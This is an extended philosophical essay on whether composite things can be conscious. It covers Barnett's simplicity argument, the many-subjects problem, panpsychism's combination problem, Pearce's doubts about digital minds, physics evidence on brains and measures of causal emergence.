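In *You are Simple*, Barnett imagines that he and the reader pinch their own arms at the same moment. Each feels a pain, and the two pains may be exactly alike, but the pair does not feel a third one. Barnett thinks that a pair of people couldn't itself feel anything, and he calls this the Datum. He sets aside the loose sense in which someone might say that a divorced couple feels anxious because both of them do, just as people say that a house is on fire when only its roof is burning.

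He then looks for something that every sufferer must have and every pair lacks, and considers four suggestions:

- A pair has too few parts. But a bigger crowd does no better. Barnett finds it absurd that everyone on earth might be in agony while the human population, as a further subject, was in bliss.
- The two people don't interact in the right way. Barnett imagines scientists who shrink two people to the size of Paul McCartney's brain hemispheres, train them to do the hemispheres' work and put them in his skull. Someone pinches McCartney's arm, one of the two identifies the signal and notifies the other, and McCartney's mouth says "Stop that!" The pair still seems unable to feel the pinch.
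- People are the wrong kind of part. But a pair of carrots, dogs or neurons seems no more likely to feel.
- A pair is only a collection. It exists however far apart its members are, whereas a clay bowl stops existing if someone scatters its atoms. But the two people in the skull also form a brain-like system that would stop existing if they left, and Barnett thinks this system is no better a candidate than the pair.

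Perhaps a sufferer needs all of these things together. To test this, Barnett moves from the pair to a human body in stages. He begins with Ned Block's nation of China, whose citizens do the work of a brain's neurons by radio. Next come a person's own neurons, each in a separate vat miles from the others and still linked by radio. On Mondays, a person replaces each neuron and works its transmitter. Last comes McCartney's intact body, seen through magical goggles that reveal its particles, so that it looks like a night sky full of stars. Barnett says that at every stage it seems absurd that the system might taste French fries. He concludes that pairs can't feel because they have parts, and that nothing else with parts can feel either.

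Barnett allows that McCartney might stay conscious throughout these stories, as a simple subject with the crowd or the cloud of particles as its body. He thinks people who say that human bodies feel usually mean only that each body belongs to someone who feels. He points out that we can imagine waking up in McCartney's body, but we can't make sense of two chairs swapping bodies.

The third of his four tests is the least convincing. Barnett says that if he tells us only that he has two objects in mind, we know that the pair feels nothing. But suppose one object is the left half of Anna's body and the other is the right half. If Anna is her body, the two halves together make up something that feels. Barnett denies that she is her body, but that is the conclusion he is trying to prove. He could say instead that the two halves are a mere collection, which would survive if someone separated them,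 whereas Anna would not. His argument would then depend on his claim that organised systems are no more capable of feeling than collections. Far fewer people will be certain of that than of the original judgement about two people pinching their arms.

The goggles are also less helpful than they seem, because they show where the particles are but not the forces between them. A chair seen through them would look like a cloud of specks too, and nobody would guess that it could hold a person up. When we look at McCartney through them, we can't see the signals passing between his neurons, which most materialists think are what matters. The explanatory gap remains, but the goggles don't add to it.

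Barnett admits that the close match between mental states and brain states is some reason to think that we are our brains. In reply, he imagines a world in which everyone knows that human heads contain billions of little men, whose states match people's mental states just as closely. He doubts that the inhabitants would take themselves to be crowds of little men. A functionalist can answer that they should. Block came close to this answer when he imagined tiny aliens in spaceships gradually replacing the particles of a human body and doing their work. He concluded that the resulting system would still feel, because he assumed that people are physical systems with brains. Barnett rightly objects that this assumes the point in dispute, but his own verdict on the little men does too.

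An earlier article, *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (Barnett 2008), makes only the more modest claim that our untutored *idea* of a conscious being requires it to be simple. Barnett thinks the same idea underlies several famous judgements, such as that zombies are possible and that the nation of China would feel nothing. If so, strong evidence that sufferers have parts would be a reason to distrust all of these judgements. A materialist could accept the whole article and use it against the critics of materialism.

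### The swarm of bees and other explanations

When Hilary Putnam proposed functionalism in 1967, he didn't want it to imply that a swarm of bees could be a single thing in pain. He therefore added a rule that nothing able to feel pain can be divided into parts that can each feel pain. Barnett imagines a colossal human figure that marches over the horizon, destroying everything in its path, and turns out to be a swarm of bees. Before firing missiles at it, we might consider how much each bee would suffer, but it seems absurd to count the swarm's own suffering as well.

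Barnett argues that Putnam's rule conflicts with functionalism. Under Putnam's rule, a system of feeling bees can't feel, however the bees are organised. According to functionalism, it makes no difference what a system's parts are as long as they do the same jobs. We could then replace each bee with an unfeeling neuron that did its job, and the new system couldn't feel either, so no system of any kind could. This reasoning is sound, so a functionalist has to give something up, most naturally Putnam's rule. A swarm organised exactly like a human brain might then feel pain. This is less strange than it sounds, because our confidence that swarms feel nothing comes from ordinary swarms.

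Other materialists keep a version of the rule and use it to explain the Datum. Andrew Bailey suggests that no conscious thing is a proper part of another. If so, two people can't make up a third subject, and neither can the citizens of China. This doesn't explain why a pair of carrots feels nothing, but a materialist can say that carrots have no nervous system. Barnett wants a single explanation that covers every pair, but it isn't clear why there has to be one. Different pairs may feel nothing for different reasons, just as one car may fail to start because it has no fuel and another because its battery is flat.

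But in Block's story, Bailey's rule implies that a woman would stop feeling as soon as conscious aliens did the work of her particles, even though her brain would work as before and she would still complain of toothache. It is hard to see why the aliens' private thoughts should affect whether her tooth hurts. The rule gives the right answer about pairs but doesn't explain why that answer is right.

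Bailey's other suggestion is that pairs don't exist. There are two people, and "the pair" is a way of talking about both of them, not a further thing that might feel or fail to feel. Anyone who says this needs to explain when several things do make up one thing.

A third reply is that pairs exist but are not substances, or things in their own right. On one definition, a substance has powers that do not reduce to the powers of its parts. Two people can lift a long table that neither could lift alone, but this power reduces to theirs because they do it just by both lifting. A conscious person would then need powers that do not reduce to those of her particles, so anyone who gives this reply has to accept strong emergence and face Kim's exclusion argument. On another definition, no substance has other substances as parts. This resembles Bailey's rule and needs a similar defence.

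Rory Madden proposes that we ordinarily think of a conscious being as all in one piece, which two people are not. Mills (2020), in *Consciousness and Topology*, argues that this can't explain the Datum, and he seems right. Two people holding hands are in one piece, at least on the everyday scale, but don't form a third subject.

In 2025 Brandon Rickabaugh defended Barnett against his critics. In his view, Barnett's argument, if it succeeds, is plausibly a defence of an immaterial self or a "bodily soul". He also argues that psychological studies of how children and adults think about minds and bodies support Barnett against one recent objection. Such studies could show that people naturally think of the subject as separate from the body, but that would support Barnett's earlier claim about our idea of a conscious being much better than his later claim about what we are.

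### Composites that earn their place by what they do

Trenton Merricks's account of when several things make up one thing favours creatures that feel. As Dorr (2002) explains in *Merricks on the existence of human organisms*, when a baseball breaks a window, its atoms, acting together, also break it, and the baseball makes no difference to whether they do. Merricks concludes that we have no reason to believe in baseballs in addition to atoms arranged in the shape of a baseball.

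Merricks thinks people differ from things like chariots because they cause things by being conscious, and the facts about their atoms don't settle whether they are conscious. A person can therefore do something that her atoms don't already do. In *Maximality and Consciousness*, Merricks (2003) says that conscious beings are the only clear examples of composites. He would dismiss Nāgasena's chariot but keep the person, whom Nāgasena also dismissed. Of the five claims, Merricks accepts (3) and rejects (5).

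Cian Dorr makes two objections. First, physicists have explained many events by the behaviour of small things, and no experiment suggests that an atom behaves differently when it is part of a conscious being. Second, we normally assume that particles obey the same laws in the sun and in a coffee cup as in the laboratory, and Dorr sees no reason to make an exception for brains, even if consciousness doesn't follow from physics.

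His other objection is about weight. A man stands on a scale, which reads 75 kilograms. His atoms together weigh 75 kilograms, which is enough to produce that reading. If the man's own weight also produces it, the reading has two causes, which is the problem Merricks raised for baseballs. If it doesn't, then presumably his shape and colour don't cause anything either. But seeing someone means having an experience that his shape and colour help to cause, so people would be invisible. Merricks could accept that the reading has two causes in the man's case, but he would then lose his reason for denying that baseballs exist.

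### One sufferer or billions

Merricks also argues that the arrangement of atoms can't settle whether they make up something conscious. Suppose a woman loses one atom from a finger. Her remaining atoms now make up a conscious woman. A moment earlier, the same atoms were in the same arrangement, so if the arrangement were enough, they would have made up a conscious being then too. That being would not have been the woman, since she had one more atom. So there would have been two conscious beings and, by the same reasoning about other atoms, a vast number. If we took this seriously, Merricks says, contemplating a haircut would be like contemplating murder, because some of these beings would not survive it.

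Cutter makes a similar argument about brains in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*. A person's brain contains a slightly smaller brain, made up of everything except one neuron. An exact physical copy of that smaller brain, kept alive in a vat and suitably stimulated, could presumably feel pain. If feeling depends only on what a thing is like physically in itself, then the smaller brain inside the person's head feels pain too.

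A brain with 86 billion neurons contains 86 billion candidate sufferers that lack just one of those neurons, and about 3.7 × 10²¹ that lack just two. A brain with 10 per cent more neurons would contain 10 per cent more of the first kind and 21 per cent more of the second. Brian Cutter points out that if all these overlapping candidates suffer, larger people would contain far more sufferers than smaller people, so we would apparently have to relieve a large person's pain first.

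Theodore Sider answers that "conscious" works like "house". A house minus one window could be a house if it stood alone, but it isn't a second house while it is part of a slightly larger one. Similarly, Sider thinks, the whole animal and its large parts all share some inner physical property, but only the largest thing that has it counts as conscious. Cutter replies that this is little comfort to the smaller thing, which in itself is just like someone in agony. Merricks objects that Sider has kept the many subjects and only changed what we call them.

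Dorr defends Sider on this point. If the smaller thing is not conscious, it feels nothing, so it has no hidden agony that we merely call something else. This makes Sider's view consistent, but it also means that a single neuron can make the difference between agony and no feeling at all. Cutter finds that wildly disproportionate. He doesn't mind the same result for houses and tables, because being a table isn't good or bad for a thing.

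A less drastic answer is that we could count a woman's toothache once, because the overlapping brains share nearly all of the activity that makes it up. We treat weight the same way. If she weighs 60 kilograms, the woman minus one hair weighs very nearly 60 kilograms, but her chair doesn't have to support 120, because the two are made of almost exactly the same matter. Cutter considers a reply of this kind and objects that if one subject has an intense pain, it would be worse if a second subject had that very pain as well. That is persuasive for two separate people, but much less so for two things that differ by a single cell. He also objects that the pain itself has slightly smaller versions, each of which would be a pain, but we needn't add those together either. A physicalist who gives this answer does have to admit that, strictly speaking, more than one thing in the chair is in pain.

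Cutter prefers dualism. If dualism is true, a law of nature could assign a single simple subject to each cluster of overlapping brains, or could randomly determine which candidate has the feelings. Such a law would have to specify where one cluster ends and another begins, so dualists also have a boundary problem.

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has an explicit rule for choosing. It gives each physical system a number, Φ, which roughly measures how much more the whole system constrains its own past and future states than its parts would if the system were cut at its weakest point. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the relevant part of a woman's brain has a Φ of 40, the same part minus one neuron has 39.9, and she and a friend in conversation together have 2. Then only the first of the three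 feels anything. The rule explains both Barnett's Datum and Putnam's bees, as long as a person has a higher Φ than a pair of people and a bee has a higher Φ than a swarm.

But if someone linked a crowd so closely that its score rose above that of each member, the members would all stop feeling and the crowd would start. The gap between 40 and 39.9 is another case where a tiny physical difference determines whether a system is in agony or feels nothing. And whether the smaller system feels depends on what surrounds it, as on Sider's view. Hedda Hassel Mørch has suggested that having the highest Φ might only *cause* a feeling, which would then belong to the system in itself rather than consist partly in facts about its surroundings. But this requires a law connecting Φ with feelings, much like the laws of the strong emergentists.

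### A hundred feelings and one more

Panpsychists accept that something made of parts can suffer, but they hold that its parts feel too. Galen Strawson arrived at a view close to panpsychism by arguing that feeling could never come from matter that lacks it. The usual objection goes back to William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If we give each of twelve people one word of a sentence to think about, nobody thinks of the whole sentence, however close together they stand. Likewise, James wrote, if we pack a hundred feelings together, each stays separate, with no awareness of the others. A hundred-and-first feeling might appear, but it would be a totally new fact that nobody could deduce from the hundred. Philosophers now call this the combination problem.

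Goff (2006), in *Experiences Don't Sum*, makes this argument against Strawson. Suppose that a brain consists of a billion particles and that each is a subject in slight pain. It is no clearer why their arrangement should produce one more subject, the person with a headache, than why an arrangement of unfeeling particles should. Strawson had rejected the idea that unfeeling particles could produce a subject as a miracle, but Goff thinks he is committed to the equally unexplained idea that feeling particles produce one.

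In that argument, Goff claims only that nobody can see how feelings combine, but he also argues that they can't combine into a feeling of a different kind. He imagines ten slightly pained particles that together make up something severely pained, which he calls BIG PAIN. If their feelings are literally parts of its feeling, then what it is like to be each particle must be part of what it is like to be BIG PAIN. But each particle feels slightly pained, and BIG PAIN doesn't. And if BIG PAIN's feeling consists only of theirs, it should feel ten slight pains, not one severe pain.

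Weights don't behave like this. A one-kilogram brick can be part of a ten-kilogram pile without the pile weighing one kilogram. Goff can answer that a feeling, unlike a brick, is nothing beyond how it feels, so if a mild ache were part of a severe one, whoever felt the severe ache would feel the mildness too. A panpsychist could reply that the ache is mild for the particle but adds to something severe for the whole. This is coherent, but nobody has explained how two subjects could feel the same feeling in different ways.

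Goff has a further objection specific to Strawson. Strawson thinks we know what experience is in itself just by having it, which is why he is sure it isn't merely a matter of structure or function. But a person with a headache doesn't notice a billion small subjects of experience. If her headache consists of them, introspection has failed to reveal something major about its nature. It might then also have failed to reveal that the headache is an ordinary brain process. Strawson replies that human experience need not resemble the experience of particles, any more than a molecule resembles an electron. This is a reason not to expect a likeness, but it doesn't restore the confidence in introspection that his argument depends on.

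### Can small feelers make a large one?

Sam Coleman accepts that subjects can't combine. In *The Real Combination Problem* he considers someone who feels cold, feels tired and smells roast beef at once. He proposes that the basic constituents of her brain have the qualities involved, such as coldness, without being subjects that feel them, so there are no small points of view to merge.

Coleman's proposal removes James's hundred isolated feelers. But because a coldness that nobody feels is not yet a feeling, Coleman is back to accepting (4) and, like the emergentists and the functionalists, rejects (5). He must also make sense of a painful quality that hurts no one. Strawson and Frege thought there could be no such thing, and the idea is no easier to believe about particles than about Buddhist moments of ownerless pain. Above all, Coleman must explain how someone comes to feel qualities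 that nobody felt before.

Luke Roelofs argues that subjects can combine. *Combining Minds* (2015) compares feelings with physical properties, which a whole often has just because its parts have theirs and stand in certain relations. In The Brains Blog's *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* (2019), Roelofs applies the comparison to mass. Every collection of particles with mass has some mass, even the front half of a trout together with the rear half of a turkey. If consciousness is as basic as mass, every collection of conscious particles should also be conscious in some way, and the world should contain indefinitely many overlapping subjects. Roelofs thinks panpsychists should accept this conclusion, though most want to avoid it.

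On this view, Barnett's Datum is false, because two people who pinch their arms form a subject, whose feelings are the two pains they already have. Barnett's most striking case, a population in bliss while all its members are in agony, couldn't happen. The overlapping brains are no longer a problem either, as long as we don't add up their shared pains.

The comparison with mass is less useful for explaining why some collections feel like *one* subject. A person can see a face and hear a voice together, but if one stranger sees the face and another hears the voice, neither experiences both. In The Brains Blog's *2. Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, Roelofs suggests that the two halves of a brain might each be conscious while the connections between them also unify their experiences. Roelofs sometimes calls this unifying relation "phenomenal binding" but admits that the term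 is only a label for something nobody yet understands.

Goff and Gregory Miller have proposed a similar relation, phenomenal bonding, which would turn several subjects into one. S. Siddharth argued in *Against Phenomenal Bonding* that this proposal begs the question. Miller (2022) responds in *A Reply to S Siddharth’s ‘Against Phenomenal Bonding’* that Siddharth's argument is unsound. Even if Miller is right, he has shown only that the relation may exist, and deriving a headache from it would also require knowing what the relation is.

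Itay Shani examines why James thought that feelings can't combine. James held that *nothing* really combines. On his view, several things act as one only in their joint effect on some further thing, as muscles do when they pull together on one tendon, and every whole is in itself just a heap. Shani objects that this would rule out molecules and organisms as well as compound minds. Heavy water harms living cells because of how its own molecules hold together, and it differs from ordinary water whether or not anyone observes it. A living body is a stronger case because it continually works to maintain its own organisation. James never meant to refute panpsychism, and he later adopted it.

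Shani is right that the argument from heaps proves far too much, but this helps panpsychists less than one might expect. The forces between its atoms explain why heavy water holds together, but nobody can yet say what would hold small feelings together. And if an organised whole can have features that a heap of the same parts would lack, a physicalist can ask why feeling shouldn't be one of them, even when the parts feel nothing.

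The two charges in Goff's article need different answers. One is that nobody can see how small feelings make a large one, and the other is that they couldn't make one. Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, find two such readings, one stronger than the other, throughout the literature. Shani and Roelofs have good replies to the claim that combination is impossible, but neither can yet derive the large feeling from the small ones.

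Panpsychists also have to say which wholes feel. John Searle asked why a thermostat should be a conscious unit when its screws, the heating system and the building are not. Basile (2010), in *It Must be True*, replies that panpsychists can distinguish groupings of particles that produce a feeling whole from those that don't. A person can then be conscious while a rock is not, though both consist of feeling particles. He admits that panpsychists need a principle for telling the groupings apart, but to his knowledge nobody has worked one out in detail.

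Panpsychism therefore mostly replaces one puzzle with another. Its defenders do gain something, because they no longer have to explain how feeling comes from matter that lacks it. Someone who knows how coldness and tiredness feel can perhaps imagine feeling both, whereas knowing about nerve cells doesn't seem to help anyone imagine either. But the toothache belongs to one person, and the dim feelings of a billion particles don't explain why she exists. If the panpsychist says that a suitable arrangement of particles creates her, the critics of (5) can say so too, without supposing that the particles feel anything.

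### Pearce on computers and unity

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, thinks most of nature lacks unity. He holds that the basic fields of physics consist of experience, but most of this experience is "mind dust", too scattered to amount to a mind. Magnus Vinding, who writes on the ethics of reducing suffering, questioned him about this in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021).

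Pearce points out that we can see twenty-two players on a football pitch at once. If a person were just 86 billion separate specks of experience, nobody would see the match, and our ancestors would have starved or been eaten. He imagines a computer in which every 1 and 0 is a speck of experience. No program, however complex or fast, would make the specks blend, because the machine works only if its bits stay separate. He concludes that a digital computer has no unified subject that could suffer, whether or not its bits feel. He says the same of artificial neural networks that run on such machines.

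Vinding restates the argument in four steps, and Pearce agrees to them:

1. Our minds are unified.
2. The mind is identical with something physical.
3. So there must be a physical state that is unified in the same way.
4. Only quantum coherent states seem to be unified in that way.

In a quantum superposition, a system is in a combination of several states at once. Pearce regards this combination as one indivisible state, and he suggests that superpositions across many neurons are our unified experiences.

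Vinding argues against minds in computers using the examples of billiard balls that knock into one another and lighthouses that exchange signals over hundreds of kilometres. Both could in principle carry out any computation, but he finds it hard to believe that either could have a single mind. Like Barnett's scattered brain, these examples persuade because we picture the separate parts and not what they do together. The neurons in a skull are also separate cells that exchange signals, but across much smaller gaps.

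Pearce accepts that last point, which is why he needs the fourth step. By his own account, ordinary neurons would no more form a single subject than the bits in a computer do. The usual estimate is that superpositions of neurons last no more than about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, while thoughts take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Pearce admits that most physicists would dismiss his idea for that reason. According to BLTC Research, Pearce's own organisation, the physicist Max Tegmark also denies that there is any problem of unity to solve.

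The third step is also open to doubt. A chair supports a sitter as a single object, even though no single indivisible state of its atoms corresponds to that unity. Pearce will say that a chair's unity, unlike a mind's, depends partly on the observer. But a brain's unity might consist in how its parts affect one another, as a living body's cohesion does. Pearce has to show that this kind of unity is not enough for feeling, and with his speck-filled computer he only restates his conviction that it isn't.

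Vinding asks why electromagnetic fields in a synchronised state wouldn't serve just as well as quantum states. Pearce replies that such fields are not minds, but his example is light whose waves are *not* in step, so he doesn't really answer the question. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) favours a theory of this kind. QRI's *Binding Problem* proposes that the shape of the brain's electromagnetic field divides the field into separate regions and so marks where one mind ends. Vinding notes that a person could accept the first three steps, remain undecided about the fourth and still doubt that today's computers have minds.

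He also asks about other kinds of machines. Pain has been useful in evolution, so it might be useful to artificial minds too, or someone might deliberately try to create suffering in a quantum computer. Pearce thinks a quantum computer might have experiences, but he would be surprised if they included pain or pleasure, which he suspects depend on the chemistry of carbon and liquid water. He calls this his best guess and gives no argument for it. When Vinding asks about computers built from living neurons, Pearce says that some could suffer, and he calls the development of laboratory-grown "mini-brains" reckless.

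Five years later, in *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, a talk in Berkeley, Pearce (2026) stated the conclusion about computers more bluntly. He called digital mind "an oxymoron" and applied this to large language models. But he told the audience to believe him only if an experiment confirmed that neurons behave as he conjectures. Until then, his argument gives people who already find scattered minds unbelievable a reason to doubt that computers suffer, but it gives nobody a good reason to be sure that they don't.

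## Evidence from physics and from the causes of pain reports

David Pearce asked his audience to wait for an experiment before believing him. Most other views about how creatures made of matter can suffer are harder to test. The table shows what people who hold each of five views should expect about derivation, the laws of physics in brains, and what makes a person say "my tooth hurts".

| View | Can anyone derive feeling from the physical facts? | Laws of physics in brains | Causes of the report |
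|---|---|---|---|
| Compound feeling | Yes, in principle | The same as elsewhere | Brain activity, and the pain consists of some of it |
| Strongly emergent feeling with causal powers | No | Different from what the laws for other arrangements imply | Brain activity and the pain, because the brain activity isn't enough |
| Strongly emergent feeling without causal powers | No | The same as elsewhere | Brain activity, which also produces the pain |
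| Feeling parts | Not from the physical facts alone | The same as elsewhere | Brain activity, whose inner nature is feeling |
| Illusionism | There is no feeling to derive, only the belief in it | The same as elsewhere | Brain activity, some of which produces the belief in feelings |

Only the second view implies that matter moves unusually in brains. The other four all predict the same movements. If a scanner recorded every particle in a woman's head while she complained of toothache, the recording would be the same whether her pain was a compound property, a by-product with no effects, the inner nature of her particles or an illusion. No outside measurement could therefore distinguish between these four views. The recording would also fit the identity theory, which holds that the pain is identical to a brain state.

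Supporters of panpsychism can add physical hypotheses to it, as Pearce did when he suggested that quantum superpositions span many neurons. An experiment could refute that hypothesis without refuting panpsychism.

The four views still differ about derivation. Nobody can measure whether a derivation exists, but chemists have set a precedent by deriving something a careful philosopher doubted anyone could.

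### The precedent of chemical bonding

In *The mind and its place in nature*, Broad thought that chemical compounds such as silver chloride were the most plausible example of emergent behaviour. But he added "so far as we know", and he thought it very probable that all atoms consist of electrically charged particles. If those particles obeyed the same laws everywhere, his mathematical archangel could predict the compounds' behaviour after all.

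In 1927, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. The method is to fix the distance between the two nuclei, calculate the lowest energy that the two electrons can have, and repeat this for other distances. When the electrons have opposite spins, the energy falls as the atoms approach, and it rises steeply if they come too close. The atoms stay bonded at the distance where the energy is lowest. The calculation uses the same charges, masses and laws as the calculation for a single hydrogen atom, with no extra law for molecules.

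The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that advances like this brought down British Emergentism, the movement that ran from Mill to Broad. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious problem for emergentism, and they point out that Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, thought physics could never fully explain life. They think emergentism declined because philosophers attacked it as incoherent and unscientific. They may well be right about the decline, but the precedent depends on whether chemists can derive bonds.

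Hilbert and Sartenaer also quote an example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Older physics could not explain how much heat it takes to warm various solids, but quantum theory can. A property that can't be derived from one theory may be derivable from a later one, so today's failure to derive feeling is weak evidence that nobody ever will.

It is also weak evidence that somebody will, because these successes, like biologists' answers to the vitalists, explain only what matter does. McLaughlin said that mental properties are not emergent if they can be given a functional analysis, which leaves open whether the feel of a toothache can be given one.

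Some philosophers think that chemistry contains strong emergence. *Open questions on emergence in chemistry* (Seifert, 2022) describes it as the main kind of emergence that philosophers have defended in chemistry. The usual example is molecular structure. Ethanol boils at 78°C and dimethyl ether at −24°C, although a molecule of either consists of two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Scerri, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure*, explains that such compounds have the same Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for a system's energy that physicists use to predict its behaviour in quantum mechanics. So the structure doesn't strictly follow from the list of particles. Robin Hendry concludes that a molecule's structure has causal powers beyond those of its particles and affects how they behave.

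In *The strong emergence of molecular structure*, Seifert (2020) objects that this evidence would also undermine part of Hendry's own view. A strong emergentist believes that a molecule's structure depends on the quantum facts, so the structure can't change unless those facts change. That dependence fails if two different structures can have the same quantum facts.

A simpler reply is that a derivation can start from the arrangement of the parts as well as a list of them, and the atoms of ethanol and dimethyl ether are arranged differently. Hendry can still ask why a molecule has a definite arrangement at all, which is a serious question about quantum mechanics. If he is right, chemistry is a precedent for wholes with new physical powers, but it provides no direct evidence about feeling.

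### Do brains obey the known laws?

If pains have powers of their own, physicists should in principle be able to find particles in brains moving in ways that the known laws don't predict. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that they almost certainly won't. He bases his case on the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak fields. It covers all the particles and forces that matter in a human body.

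Physicists expect the theory to hold wherever gravity is weak and particles don't exchange too much energy when they interact. Experiments have confirmed it for exchanges of up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electronvolts. Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's limits by a factor of a billion for it to fail at the energies of chemical reactions in a brain.

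Carroll also argues that if another field affected neurons enough to matter, physicists would have found it long ago. He makes a similar argument about whether electrons could have moods. To calculate how electrons scatter, physicists add up contributions from all the states an electron can be in. If electrons could be happy or sad as well as having different spins, the extra contributions would make the results clash with experiments. If all electrons are always happy, the results stay the same, but their happiness has no measurable effect.

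Nobody has tested the theory in a working brain with anything like this precision, because nobody can calculate from it what even one neuron should do. Successful predictions about nerves start from measurements of nerves and are much rougher. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the electric currents through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre and calculated that an impulse should travel along it at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2 metres per second. A comparison this rough could not have revealed a departure of one part in a million.

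Even a fairly large effect would be hard to identify. Suppose a junction between two neurons releases its chemical messenger 30 per cent of the time, and pain alone would raise this to 31 per cent. An experimenter would need about 33,000 observations with pain and 33,000 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. She would then have to show that ordinary chemistry couldn't explain it, which is harder because a brain in pain differs chemically from one that is not.

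The case against unusual physics in brains therefore relies on extending results from small systems to very large ones. Carroll concedes that present data don't necessarily rule out new laws that apply only to complex collections of particles. This matters because strong emergentists think the arrangement of matter makes the difference, not unusual energies, so the factor of a billion doesn't count against them.

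Carroll's argument from locality does count against them. In the Core Theory, what a field does at any point depends only on the fields at that point and how they are changing there. An electron obeys the same equations in a rock and in a brain, and it has no internal parts that could register what distant cells are doing. A law that made it respond to the arrangement of millions of neurons would violate locality. Carroll contrasts electrons with bacteria, whose internal machinery responds to their surroundings and lets them change the activity of their genes when their population becomes dense.

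He adds that a brain is almost empty by the standards of particle physics. It contains about 10²⁷ particles, or fewer than one per 100,000 cubes with sides equal to the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in quantum physics. This point is less persuasive, because strong emergentists don't claim that feeling comes from packing particles tightly.

Broad saw no reason to rule out new and unpredictable behaviour at some level of complexity. This is logically possible, but anyone who proposes it now has to give up locality, which has been extremely successful, and explain what happens to energy. If pain changed an electron's mass or charge, energy and momentum would no longer balance unless something mental made up the difference. Appealing to quantum chance doesn't avoid the problem, because quantum theory gives exact probabilities for measurement results. If pain made one result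 more common than the theory predicts, that would also be a new law.

This makes it unlikely that feelings have physical powers of their own, though the evidence would be stronger if it came from brains. The evidence doesn't count against the other four views. Carroll argues separately against some of them. If a physical state always leads to a certain feeling, and the feeling always leads to a certain action, we can predict the action from the physical state alone. He therefore finds it hard to see what adding feelings to physics would explain.

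A panpsychist can accept the prediction and still say that the feeling does something, because she thinks it is the inner nature of whatever has the effects that physics describes. On her view, feeling can exist even though the equations omit it. But she then needs a reason from outside physics to believe in it, and the only one available is that we ourselves feel.

### Measures of causal emergence

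Some researchers look for emergence without expecting any new physics. They calculate whether a large-scale description of a system does better in some respect than a detailed one. They call a positive result "causal emergence", and some also speak of "downward causation", so readers can easily mistake their results for evidence of strong emergence.

A pair of coins can illustrate the two best-known measures. Once a second, a machine turns both coins over or leaves both alone, with equal probability. Someone who knows that both coins show heads can't tell whether they will next show two heads or two tails, but knowing only that the coins match is enough to be certain that they will still match.

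In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) scores a description by adding its determinism and specificity and subtracting 1. Determinism is high when each state leaves little doubt about the next. For a system with n states, it is 1 − H/log₂ n, where H is the average uncertainty about the next state, in bits. Specificity is high when different states lead to different results.

The coins have four detailed states: two heads, two tails, and the two ways of showing one of each. Each state has two equally likely successors, so H is 1 bit and determinism is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the four states are equally likely at the start, they are equally likely a second later, so specificity is 1. The detailed description scores 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. The large-scale description has two states, matching and not matching, and each always leads to itself. Its determinism and specificity are both 1, so it scores 1, and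 its gain of 0.5 over the detailed description is the causal emergence.

An earlier version of Hoel's theory multiplied each score by log₂ n, so both descriptions of the coins scored 1 bit, which meant no emergence. The new version corrects this.

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) introduces the other measure, Ψ. It is the information that a large-scale property gives about its own future, minus the information that each part gives about that future. If we know whether the coins match now, we can predict with certainty whether they will match next, which is 1 bit of information if both answers are equally likely. Knowing the state of only one coin, left or right, gives no information about this. So Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, and any value above zero counts as causal emergence.

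In large systems, the original formula can subtract the same information many times. If ten birds each give the same 0.2 bits about where their flock is heading, the formula subtracts 2 bits when it should subtract 0.2. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*. They first add back the extra copies of information that all the parts share (9 × 0.2 = 1.8 bits here), then make finer corrections for smaller groups. For the coins, the correction is zero. With the new formula, they detected emergence in data from simulated and real flocks.

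A high score on either measure doesn't show strong emergence. The coins get Hoel's highest possible score for a description, but they go on matching simply because turning both over can't change whether they match. Each bird in the simulation steers towards the centre of the flock, avoids its nearest neighbour and lines up with the birds around it, and the program has no separate rule for the flock. A 2024 survey, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, reports that Ψ and its companion measures also detect collisions between moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules determine the state of every cell.

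Hoel says that causal emergence can occur in systems that are fully reducible to their parts. His scores rise because the large-scale description removes uncertainty. If we could see inside the coin machine, and each complete state of the coins and the machine led to a different next state, the detailed description would also score 1, so there would be no gain.

Ψ has a similar limitation. Sas and colleagues apply it only to large-scale properties that add no information about what the parts will do next once we know the present state of every part. Any property that depends strictly on the parts meets this condition, whether it follows from their ordinary laws or from a special law of its own. A toothache could therefore get the same score whether it was a compound property or a strongly emergent one.

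Researchers still disagree about what to measure. Hoel objects to measures like Ψ because they depend on how varied the data happen to be, and *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) says that the nature of emergence is still unresolved. But *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) says that scientists who talk about emergence nearly always mean the weak kind. These measures may help neuroscientists decide whether to describe pain in terms of single cells or whole brain regions, and either choice is compatible with all five views.

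### Tracing a report of pain to its source

Cooper suggested investigating the reports themselves. In his story of the magic box, the machine gives the same report whether or not the box contains something that suffers. *Sentience* applies the same idea to an ordinary computer. A damage sensor sends a number to the processor. The program looks up what the number stands for, finds a label that a programmer wrote, and displays "Ouch! That hurt!" The program never checks whether anything felt pain, and processors have no instruction for reading feelings.

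If the programmer replaced the text with a request for more, the machine would display that whenever someone damaged it. Cooper thought an honest machine would report only that it had received data indicating likely damage.

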